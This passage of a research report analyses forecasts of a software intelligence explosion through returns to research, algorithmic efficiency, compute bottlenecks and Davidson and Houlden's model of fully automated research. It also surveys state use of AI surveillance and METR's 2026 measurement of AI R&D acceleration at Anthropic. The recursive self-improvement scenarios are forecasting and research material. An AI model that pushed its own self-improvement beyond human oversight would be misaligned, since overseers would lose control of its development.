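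Even 9 percent may be too high, because engineers' labour is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has that weight in research and the elasticity of substitution is 1, quadrupling labour productivity raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 percent per point.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If uplift went from nothing to 1.5-fold over the first eight points and then to fourfold over the last eight, the average gain per point would have been 5 percent in the first half and 13 percent in the second. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

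### How easily the answer changes

Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The next table applies their formula to that range, with research effort still tripling every year. The calculations are this report's own.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Returns to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42 percent |
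| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18 percent |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15 percent |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13 percent |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7 percent |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold falls to 7 percent. The observed 9 percent exceeds that, so the conclusion changes to self-sustaining acceleration. But if the true uplift was twofold instead of fourfold, the observed figure falls to 4 percent, which is again too low. To meet the condition, efficiency has to grow about sevenfold a year with a fourfold uplift, or about 50-fold with a twofold uplift.

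The growth of research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out, partly because nobody outside the company knows how much of its research budget that compute represents. If it is 10 percent of the budget and grows 100-fold in a year while everything else triples, research effort grows 4.3-fold. The returns to research then fall to about 0.8, because the same rate of improvement took more effort, and the threshold rises to 20 percent.

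Cunningham and colleagues also describe another way to estimate how research effort responds to capability. Older work on the trade-off between training and inference compute implies that one more ECI point is equivalent to 15 to 30 percent more copies of the same AI. The effect on research depends on the share of a company's research spending that goes to running AI. That share would have to be at least half to reach the 15 percent threshold, even if a point is equivalent to 30 percent more copies, though a quarter could be enough to reach the 7 percent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this share. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* begins to fill such gaps by covering how the company allocates its compute.

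All these calculations assume that AI effort produces improvements in the same way that human effort has. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns on human labour fell much more slowly. If the same is true of AI research in general, the historical returns to research overstate the returns to AI effort.

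### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually calculate how much of a rise in capability comes from more training compute and attribute the rest to better algorithms. The table shows five estimates used by Cunningham and colleagues or by Tadepalli. The ranges are 90 or 95 percent confidence intervals, converted to yearly growth.

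| What researchers measured | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Training of image-recognition models | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Running open models at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | not given |

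The first estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues round to threefold, covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses improvements in the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining but had capability scores of 127 and 149. If these are ECI scores, the 22-point gap equals the gain from about 30 times as much compute, at the rate Cunningham and colleagues use. An estimate based on pretraining would miss this gain entirely, although efficiency rose by less than 30-fold because some of the gain came from the extra compute that reinforcement learning takes.

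Mistakes about compute also distort the estimates, and outsiders have had to guess how much compute recent models used. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, indicates in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the guesses about Anthropic have typically been too high. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter on the post points out that the very strongest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

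Outsiders who overestimate the compute used by a newer model will underestimate the gain in efficiency. Suppose they calculate that efficiency tripled each year for two years, a ninefold gain, but the newer model used a quarter of the compute they assumed. The true gain was then 36-fold, or sixfold a year. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, sixfold annual growth lowers the threshold to about 9 percent per ECI point, almost exactly the gain that a fourfold uplift implies.

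Kaplan's statement is about the share of progress that came from algorithms, but the acceleration condition depends on how fast algorithms improve. If training compute barely grew, even slow algorithmic improvement would account for most of the progress. Kaplan also considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers use large amounts of compute to find the algorithms that later reduce the compute needed for training.

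The newest data suggest that pretraining progress sped up in 2026. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly each predicts unseen text, in this case from the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Loss can fall because of better algorithms, better data or more compute, so its decline alone does not show how fast efficiency is growing. The slow period may also be unusual, because OpenAI was then getting large gains from reinforcement learning, which do not appear in pretraining loss.

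### Gains that depend on scale

A software intelligence explosion would have to happen on a fixed stock of chips, but nearly all past algorithmic progress happened while companies were rapidly adding compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) investigated how much this matters. An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions responsible by removing candidates from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed.

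Together, the inventions tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7 times, so combining the gains that individual papers report can exaggerate progress. Other inventions, such as better ways of choosing data, might contribute a further factor of somewhat less than ten. The total would then be less than 100-fold, a small fraction of 22,000.

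Most of the missing gain seems to come from inventions whose benefits grow with compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, contributed the most. It replaced an older design called the LSTM, which needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the transformer's advantage grows to about 350-fold at the compute of leading models in 2023. A better balance between model size and training data brought another 3.7-fold gain.

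These two changes make up 88 percent of the progress the researchers can account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributed only about a 2.6-fold gain over 11 years, or 9 percent a year. However, the largest model in their experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), thousands of times fewer than a leading model, so the figure of 350 depends on the trend continuing far beyond the sizes they tested.

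If they are right, part of the apparent steady stream of discoveries was one discovery becoming more valuable as companies bought chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising only efficiency to 1,000 changes nothing, but raising both to 1,000 brings capability to 1,000,000. In this model, a million AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could invent excellent algorithms that nobody had enough compute to use.

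The same data have a more hopeful explanation. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms other than those that work best at large scale. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would search for different improvements, as university groups with small budgets already do. In that case, past progress at small scale would be too low an estimate of what they could find.

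Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that dependence on scale makes an explosion less likely but expects the effect to be small because of how AI companies probably measure their progress. If a company uses its current compute to compare its newest algorithm with the one from a few months earlier, chip growth over those months inflates the result only slightly. A ten-year comparison includes a decade of chip growth, so the argument applies less to the public estimates in the table, several of which cover about that long. Davidson is guessing about the companies' methods and asks them to publish the data.

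### An explosion in half of the simulations

Tadepalli's model has separate conditions for efficiency and for capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Each condition requires a return above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli averages four estimates of yearly growth, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running open models, and gets 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Converting both figures to continuous growth rates gives a return of 1.07.

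The capability estimate starts from the growth of METR's time horizon since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and the rest to compute. Tadepalli then estimates how much research a longer horizon automates, using the lengths of METR's tasks as a stand-in for the lengths of research tasks. On this basis, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The resulting return is 3.45.

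Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values.

| | Main estimate | 95 percent of simulations | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56 percent |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85 percent |
| Both | | | 49 percent |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The main capability estimate is also above the median simulation result of 2.01.

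Efficiency growth is the most important unknown. Learning its true value would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurs in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

The efficiency return is so close to 1 that reasonable choices move it above or below 1. If Tadepalli had used only the cost of running open models, it would be about 1.4. If research effort included compute for experiments, which has grown faster than staff, it would be 0.8. Using Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of progress that does not depend on scale would lower it to 0.1.

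The capability return has more room for error. Only 15 of METR's tasks with measured human times take longer than four hours, and Tadepalli uses those to estimate how much long work remains. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers the return to about 1.4, which still meets the condition. It would be a worse problem if METR's tidy tasks were a poor stand-in for research, because a model could master long tasks of this kind and still be unable to choose a research direction.

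The model leaves out compute for experiments and training, so a compute shortage cannot stop an explosion in any of the simulations. Including this limit could only lower the 49 percent estimate. The model also gives no special role to AI with better research judgement than any human, and including one could raise the estimate.

### Whether researchers can do without more compute

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the bottleneck in experiments. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee if compute and researchers are good substitutes, or by keeping the two closer to a fixed proportion if they are complements.

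When Whitfill and Wu treated all research compute as the input, they found an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58. Each 1 percent rise in pay relative to the price of compute was associated with 2.58 percent more compute per employee. If this estimate is right, abundant AI labour could make up for a fixed stock of chips.

Then they counted the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its best model, and the estimated elasticity became −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

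The same data can support both answers, depending on whether compute is priced by the operation or by the experiment. Operations became cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if it were replacing labour. But leading models grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive, even relative to pay. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them.

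The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. The estimates would still hold if the true ratio was different but constant. If it changed over time, both could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong because the assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance.

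The first result also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as similar throughout, but an elasticity below 1 makes endless acceleration on fixed chips implausible. At 0.89, compute would still be only a weak constraint in practice. With equal weight on thinking and compute, unlimited thinking could raise research output about 300-fold, whereas at an elasticity near zero it would hardly raise output at all.

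### How fast and how large an explosion would be

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that has fully automated its research, replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's supply of chips stays fixed, and it never pauses the work to check that it is safe. The table gives the chance that progress would then speed up by the amounts shown, with progress measured in years at the recent pace.

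| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60 percent | about 40 percent |
| At least 10 years | about 20 percent | about 10 percent |

Davidson and Houlden don't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a fundamentally new approach to AI. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers. The percentages apply only if a company automates its research completely, so the chance of an intelligence explosion by any particular date must be lower.

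The first input is how much faster software improves as soon as AI systems start doing the research. The estimate is 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Surveys of AI researchers pointed to 10 times or more, and a simple economic model gave 15, but Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

The second input is the returns to research, for which they reach a median of 1.2 through a series of adjustments.

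| Adjustment | Returns to research |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms also make AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer exploit ever-larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find before full automation | 1.2 |

Most of these steps are judgements, and the final figure is sensitive to them. Without the doubling in the second row, the same series ends at about 0.6, and progress slows from the start. The step for larger hardware accounts for dependence on scale by removing 44 percent of the returns, based on two estimates for image recognition. If the 88 percent that Gundlach and colleagues found for language models applied instead, the returns would fall from 3 to about 0.4 at that step. Davidson and Houlden allow for such errors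 with a wide range of 0.4 to 3.6.

The third input is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training the first fully automated researchers will take 100 to 1,000,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They multiply this by 10,000 to 10 billion to account for improvements on the brain, such as more and better data. The total is 6 to 16 tenfold improvements, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. They call this their most uncertain input, and no past record of AI progress covers gains anywhere near that size.

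In Davidson and Houlden's model, the returns to research fall steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. Starting from 1.2, they drop below 1 a sixth of the way there, and progress begins to slow. In the median case, therefore, most of the compression comes from the initial jump. If software improves eight times as fast for a year, it makes eight years of progress at the old pace. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of all AI progress, so this equals four years of total progress, even if the pace never rises again. If algorithms account for more than half, as Kaplan indicates, the same jump would compress more years of total progress into one.

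The initial jump depends in turn on how easily labour can substitute for compute in experiments, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle. The simple model behind the 15-fold estimate assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between the two. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, 900 times as much labour would at most double the pace of research, which is the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. A company that fully automated its research but kept its stock of chips fixed would then make about as much total progress in a year as it does now with human researchers and a growing supply of compute.

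## Documented use of AI by governments and their opponents

Researchers assemble case records from leaked documents, procurement notices, court filings, forensic examinations of phones, and interviews with people the police arrested. These records are often newer than the data in the statistical studies, and they show how particular officials used particular tools.

### Six systems in six countries

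In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez compared six AI systems, each in a different country. They followed each one through ten stages, from the first idea to its present state, including purchase, testing and launch. They looked for features that help officials coerce people, escape oversight, control information, punish opposition in advance or single out minorities.

| System | Country | Official purpose | Finding |
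|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reading car number plates | Cameras in over 6,000 cities; police log such vague reasons for searches that audits are ineffective |
| Face recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects in public places | Officers have wide discretion over what counts as proportionate use |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | In tests, it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
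| Lavender | Israel | Identifying militants in Gaza | About 10 percent of identifications were wrong |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Identifying security threats in Xinjiang | Officials used it to target Uyghurs for detention |
| Sfera | Russia | Paying by face on the Moscow metro | By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests |

Several of the systems connect data that other agencies collected for other purposes. Sfera can draw on passport and local government records, and the Xinjiang platform can draw on medical records, utility data and a database of second-hand cars. This fits the complementarity model, in which the state's advantage comes from the data it holds.

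Formal human checks were often cursory. The Israeli military said that analysts verified Lavender's targets, but investigative reporters found that analysts spent 20 seconds confirming only that a target was male. The law also left gaps, such as the exemption for intelligence and police work in Russia's 2022 law on biometric data.

Sfera and the Xinjiang platform are the most centralised of the six. The executive controls them, they combine many sources of data, and few people outside the security services can veto what they do. Shortly before major holidays, Moscow police have arrested people who attended past protests, when nobody had planned a new one.

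Flock Safety's network is the most fragmented. Businesses, neighbourhood associations and police forces run their own cameras, and private customers own the footage they collect. No single body could dismantle this American network, whereas a government could switch off Sfera with one order. Informal sharing gives federal agencies a way around state laws that restrict access to the data. The company can't detect abuse by its users, and it is unclear who is responsible when it happens.

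None of this required very capable AI. In Xinjiang, the authorities used advanced image recognition to collect much of the data, but they used simple rules to decide whom to detain. Sania and colleagues conclude that AI-enabled authoritarianism is a present danger that does not depend on future models. Forecasters can therefore learn little from these cases about how much more a capable model would add.

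They also argue that a country's type of government does not fully explain which systems have these features. The six cases can't settle this, because each country contributes only one system and the systems do very different jobs. What happened after the tests also differed. Amsterdam scrapped SlimmeCheck after audits found bias, and only the Dutch and British systems had independent evaluations. They deliberately postponed studying features that limit abuse, so their study can't test the hypothesis of authoritarian bias.

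### Protesters, politicians and their phones

Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) collects cases from a wider range of countries. The London campaign group covers face recognition, social media monitoring, spyware, mass interception of communications, and tools that copy the contents of a phone. Its cases involve both democratic and authoritarian governments. For example, the group says the US State Department checks the social media of student visa applicants.

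Spyware breaks into a phone through flaws in its software, and this doesn't require a language model. AI becomes important afterwards, when someone has to read everything the phone contained.

In the Brazilian state of Sergipe, a face recognition system wrongly matched a Black man named Bastos. He described the experience on social media, and the public reaction led the state government to suspend police use of the technology, according to The Brasilians (2026). The newspaper also cites a report by Brazil's public defenders and a research centre, which found that more than half of police stops prompted by face recognition in Brazil involved the wrong person. The Sergipe case illustrates the calibration dilemma in a country where public anger could change policy.

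Smalley (2026) reports in *Large group of Serbian opposition, activist figures targeted with spyware* that at least 14 people in Serbia, including a member of parliament and student protesters, have been targeted with advanced spyware since December 2025. Some of the students were organising for local elections in March, hoping to remove the ruling party. A television network friendly to that party read one victim's text messages live on air. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) confirms one infection by forensic examination. Such an examination can establish which software was on a phone and when, but identifying who ordered the attack requires other evidence.

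After students in India began mass protests over leaked exam papers, police sent vans with 360-degree cameras and AI facial recognition to scan the crowds and match faces against police databases. According to the Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter*, activists have asked the Delhi High Court and the Supreme Court to declare this surveillance unconstitutional and order the police to destroy the data.

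### The trade in surveillance tools

Chinese and American companies sell surveillance AI in similar numbers of deals, according to trade data, and documented cases also include European sellers. In Phuket, Thailand, the government hired a British company to provide video analysis connected to international databases of wanted people, according to CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups. Schmidt and Coelho (2026), in *Blocked in Europe, deployed abroad*, traced European face recognition software to public schools in Brazil, while Europe was trying to restrict such systems at home.

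Surveillance tools can be cheap. Argentina spent at least $1.2 million in 2024 and 2025 on technology that included face recognition, aerial surveillance and software for monitoring social media, according to Amnesty International. At an assumed $20,000 per officer, the same money would pay 60 police officers for a year. Amnesty says the surveillance deters protest, but it relies on interviews with 21 people, which are better evidence of their fear than of any effect on turnout.

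Sellers of phone-hacking tools find it hard to take them back. *Russia used Cellebrite tech to hack prominent activist* (Krapiva and Oribhabor, 2026) describes how Russian authorities broke into the phone of the activist Andrey Pivovarov with a tool from the Israeli company Cellebrite, which had said it no longer sold to Russia. A sales ban does little about equipment that the police already own or can buy from a reseller. Cellebrite also sells to democracies, and public bodies in the EU and Britain have spent millions on its tools, according to Statewatch's *EU and UK spent millions on Israeli phone cracking tech despite risks* (2026).

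### China: dense surveillance and thousands of protests

If AI surveillance could prevent opposition, it should have done so by now in China, where the state has face recognition across its cities, a national police database and tight control of social media. The state is still adding to these systems. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) cites police tenders showing that drone fleets now patrol protest-prone parts of Tibet.

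People in China protest often. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026) has counted protests and other acts of dissent since June 2022, using news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media.

| Quarter | Events recorded | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | 655 | up 21 percent |
| July to September 2025 | 1,392 | up 45 percent |
| October to December 2025 | 1,363 | up 8 percent |
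| April to June 2026 | 846 | down 45 percent |
| July to September 2026 | 948 | down 33 percent |

Freedom House counted 5,343 events in 2025, 44 percent more than in 2024, according to *中國「異見」遍地開花* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the Monitor's newest issue.

More grievances probably explain most of the rise in 2025. The economy was slowing, and more companies could not pay their workers. In the four months before the Lunar New Year of 2026, wage protests were 60 percent more common than a year earlier. Rural protests rose 70 percent in 2025, mostly over local governments taking land to raise money.

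Better counting is a less convincing explanation. According to Freedom House, the project lost US government funding in 2025 and its database was offline for part of the year. Its search methods could still have improved, and the counts are not adjusted for how hard the staff searched.

The fall in recorded protests in 2026 is harder to interpret. On 12 February, China's internet regulator told platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half, and believes that this explains much of the decline.

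How much censorship lowers the Monitor's count depends on how many posts each protest produces. Suppose the Monitor has a one in three chance of seeing each post before it disappears, and needs to see only one post to find a protest. If censorship halves that chance, the Monitor will find 50 percent fewer of the protests that produce one post, 40 percent fewer of those that produce three, and 15 percent fewer of those that produce ten. The count could therefore fall by 45 percent with no change in actual protest if most protests produce very few posts.

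Other evidence is mixed. Protest posts on Douyin also dropped in early 2024, but recorded protests rose that quarter, so fewer posts don't necessarily lead to a lower count. On the other hand, protests by small businesses reached a record 81 in the first half of 2026, up from 64 a year earlier, despite the censorship. At least some grievances were still growing, but nobody outside the government can say whether protest as a whole rose or fell.

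Censorship hides protests from other citizens as well as researchers. Freedom House points out that people in China may not know how common protest is even in their own city. Hiding posts could therefore discourage protest without any arrests. The Monitor's data don't show how much of this work AI does and how much human censors do.

### Whether protest means weak control

Surveillance can prevent protests even while their total number rises. If grievances double the number of protests and face recognition then prevents a quarter of them, the total still rises by half. So the studies that found less unrest where police had more face recognition could be right even though the national count was rising.

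Most of these protests also do not challenge the Communist Party. In the second quarter of 2026, homeowners led 36 percent of them, workers 24 percent and rural residents 18 percent. Many protesters wanted unpaid wages or lower management fees. The party can allow some of these protests and learn from them. Disputes with property management companies have become the main cause of homeowner protests, and the government's urban renewal plan for 2026 to 2030 makes regulating those companies a priority.

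A local complaint becomes a larger test when it turns against the authorities. In June 2026, people in Chongqing gathered outside the home of a man whom activists accused of adopting cats and dogs in order to kill them. Police detained some of them on the first day, which brought out more residents. The protest lasted four days before police broke it up and censors removed the hashtags. Freedom House has documented at least 30 cases since 2024 in which harm to a person or animal brought hundreds of people onto the streets.

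Surveillance can hardly help the authorities foresee a gathering as sudden as this one, but they still ended the protest within days, and it did not spread into a national movement. Freedom House's *The CCP is Trying—and Failing—to Extinguish Defiance among Chinese Citizens* is right that defiance persists, but whether protesters in different cities can act together matters more for the party's survival.

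In November 2022, crowds gathered to mourn the victims of a fire in Urumqi that had happened during China's COVID-19 lockdowns, and people held up blank sheets of white paper to protest the restrictions. The protests spread across the country, including to wealthy Shanghai, and Xi Jinping eventually abandoned the lockdown policy (Noubel 2023, *Chinese citizens find ways to dissent despite the risks*).

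China's 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns are the best evidence that dense surveillance does not make a national protest impossible. A grievance that everyone shares needs little organising, so there may be few organisers for the police to find in advance. The protests may also have forced the government to end the lockdowns, but the timing alone can't prove it, because lockdowns were already expensive and becoming less effective against a more contagious virus. The party stayed in power after the policy changed, and surveillance can still help police find protesters after a protest it failed to prevent.

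### What opponents have gained

Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, describe gains for both governments and their opponents. AI lets security services search messages, bank records and drone footage much faster than people can, and falling prices have made it affordable for poorer governments. They report that the average country's score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and they consider AI a big factor.

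The scores cannot establish that, because they also reflect internet shutdowns, which require no AI, and because governments that wanted more control would have used other methods too. According to the essay, the number of countries above the average also rose, from 86 to 91. This is weaker evidence than the rise in the average, because that number depends on how the scores are spread and can rise even when repression falls.

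Feldstein and Joshi argue that technology has made corruption much harder to hide from citizens. In Hungary, exposing official corruption and reaching voters outside state-controlled media helped unseat a powerful incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters used smartphones and social media to spread anger about nepotism, and forced their leaders from office.

These are important political defeats for incumbents, but the essay does not show that AI caused them. Smartphones and social media could have been enough. CIVICUS Lens' *Facial recognition* describes how, before the election, Hungarian authorities gained the power to use face recognition to identify anyone at a Pride march. Participants faced fines, and organisers faced up to a year in prison. The government still lost the election, in a country where votes still decided who governed.

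The China Dissent Monitor is a clearer example of AI used for accountability. It uses a machine-learning algorithm from the non-profit group Doublethink Lab to help find posts about protests, some of which disappear within minutes, and people check the results. By September 2026 it had recorded 16,845 events. *The Guardian* used its data to publish the first report of the rise in rural protests. Like the Brazilian software Rosie, the Monitor lets a small group do the work of a large staff. But it depends on short-term funding, and there is no obvious way for its findings to reach a court or affect an election inside China.

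### Whether suppliers can refuse

AI companies could also limit repression by refusing to supply the technology. The most prominent test is Anthropic's dispute with the US military. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred it from military contracts.

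Courts have reached opposite results on the label's two versions, which were issued under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one version to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the other. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the ruling a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that one of the three judges dissented.

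On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the secretary denied the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse judged that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

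In the September ruling, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This reasoning matters for other suppliers because a company can enforce limits on how its product is used only if it keeps some control over it. If companies can lose government contracts for keeping that control, fewer will try to keep it. Anthropic similarly warns in its petition that companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

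The government has a serious argument against supplier limits. Voters can remove a government that misuses its weapons, but they can't remove a company's board, and an army has reason to avoid software that its maker could restrict during a war. The argument is weaker where elections and courts work poorly, which is also where supplier limits would be most valuable.

Refusal also achieves little if a competitor will do the work. A company has more influence when customers use its model on its servers, because it can notice abuse and close the account. According to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government that was misusing Claude. A government that runs a freely available model on its own computers does not face this obstacle.

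### What case records leave out

Researchers choose these cases because a government used AI or a related technology, which makes it hard to learn what the technology changed. Suppose 20 of 100 governments with AI surveillance jail protest organisers, and so do 20 of 100 governments without it. A researcher who collects only cases of AI-assisted repression would find the first 20 but not the other 20, and so could not tell that AI made no difference to how many governments jailed organisers.

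The search for cases is also uneven. Campaign groups look for abuse, so they have little reason to document lawful government use of AI. Sania and colleagues needed public information in English, and found less about oversight and safeguards in Russia, China and the Israeli military than elsewhere. Activists in dictatorships have strong reasons to hide their tools, so their use of AI may be the least documented.

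Even a complete record of one country would not show what would have happened there without AI. Russian police arrested protesters before Sfera existed. The 141 detentions show that the system helped police find people, but some of them might have gone to jail anyway.

Places that stop using a system offer a partial substitute. If the Delhi High Court banned face recognition at protests, researchers could compare later protests in Delhi with those in Indian cities where the police still used it. A nationwide ban by the Supreme Court would protect more people but leave no Indian city for comparison.

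## Measurements inside AI companies

In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine much of the internal data that outsiders usually have to guess at. METR's findings are the best public evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

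*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and neither tried out the unreleased models nor asked to. The records included the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. These dates matter because a model can help build its successor before being released to the public, or without ever being released.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A few disagreed, and METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

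As Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, well-specified tasks are ones that software or a language model can grade, and METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to messier work. Even in programming, the people who maintain software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests on one popular benchmark, according to a summary in METR's *Notes*.

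### The benchmark result

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Version of the analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate before the newest unreleased models | about 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis, including those models | 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
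| METR's range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The first figure comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. The unreleased models continue along the steeper line, which makes it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue this.

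The confidence interval makes the main result look more certain than it is because, according to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from METR's choice of models and its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Changing the assumption about difficulty gives results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than METR assumed, for instance, the newest models have improved less than their scores suggest.

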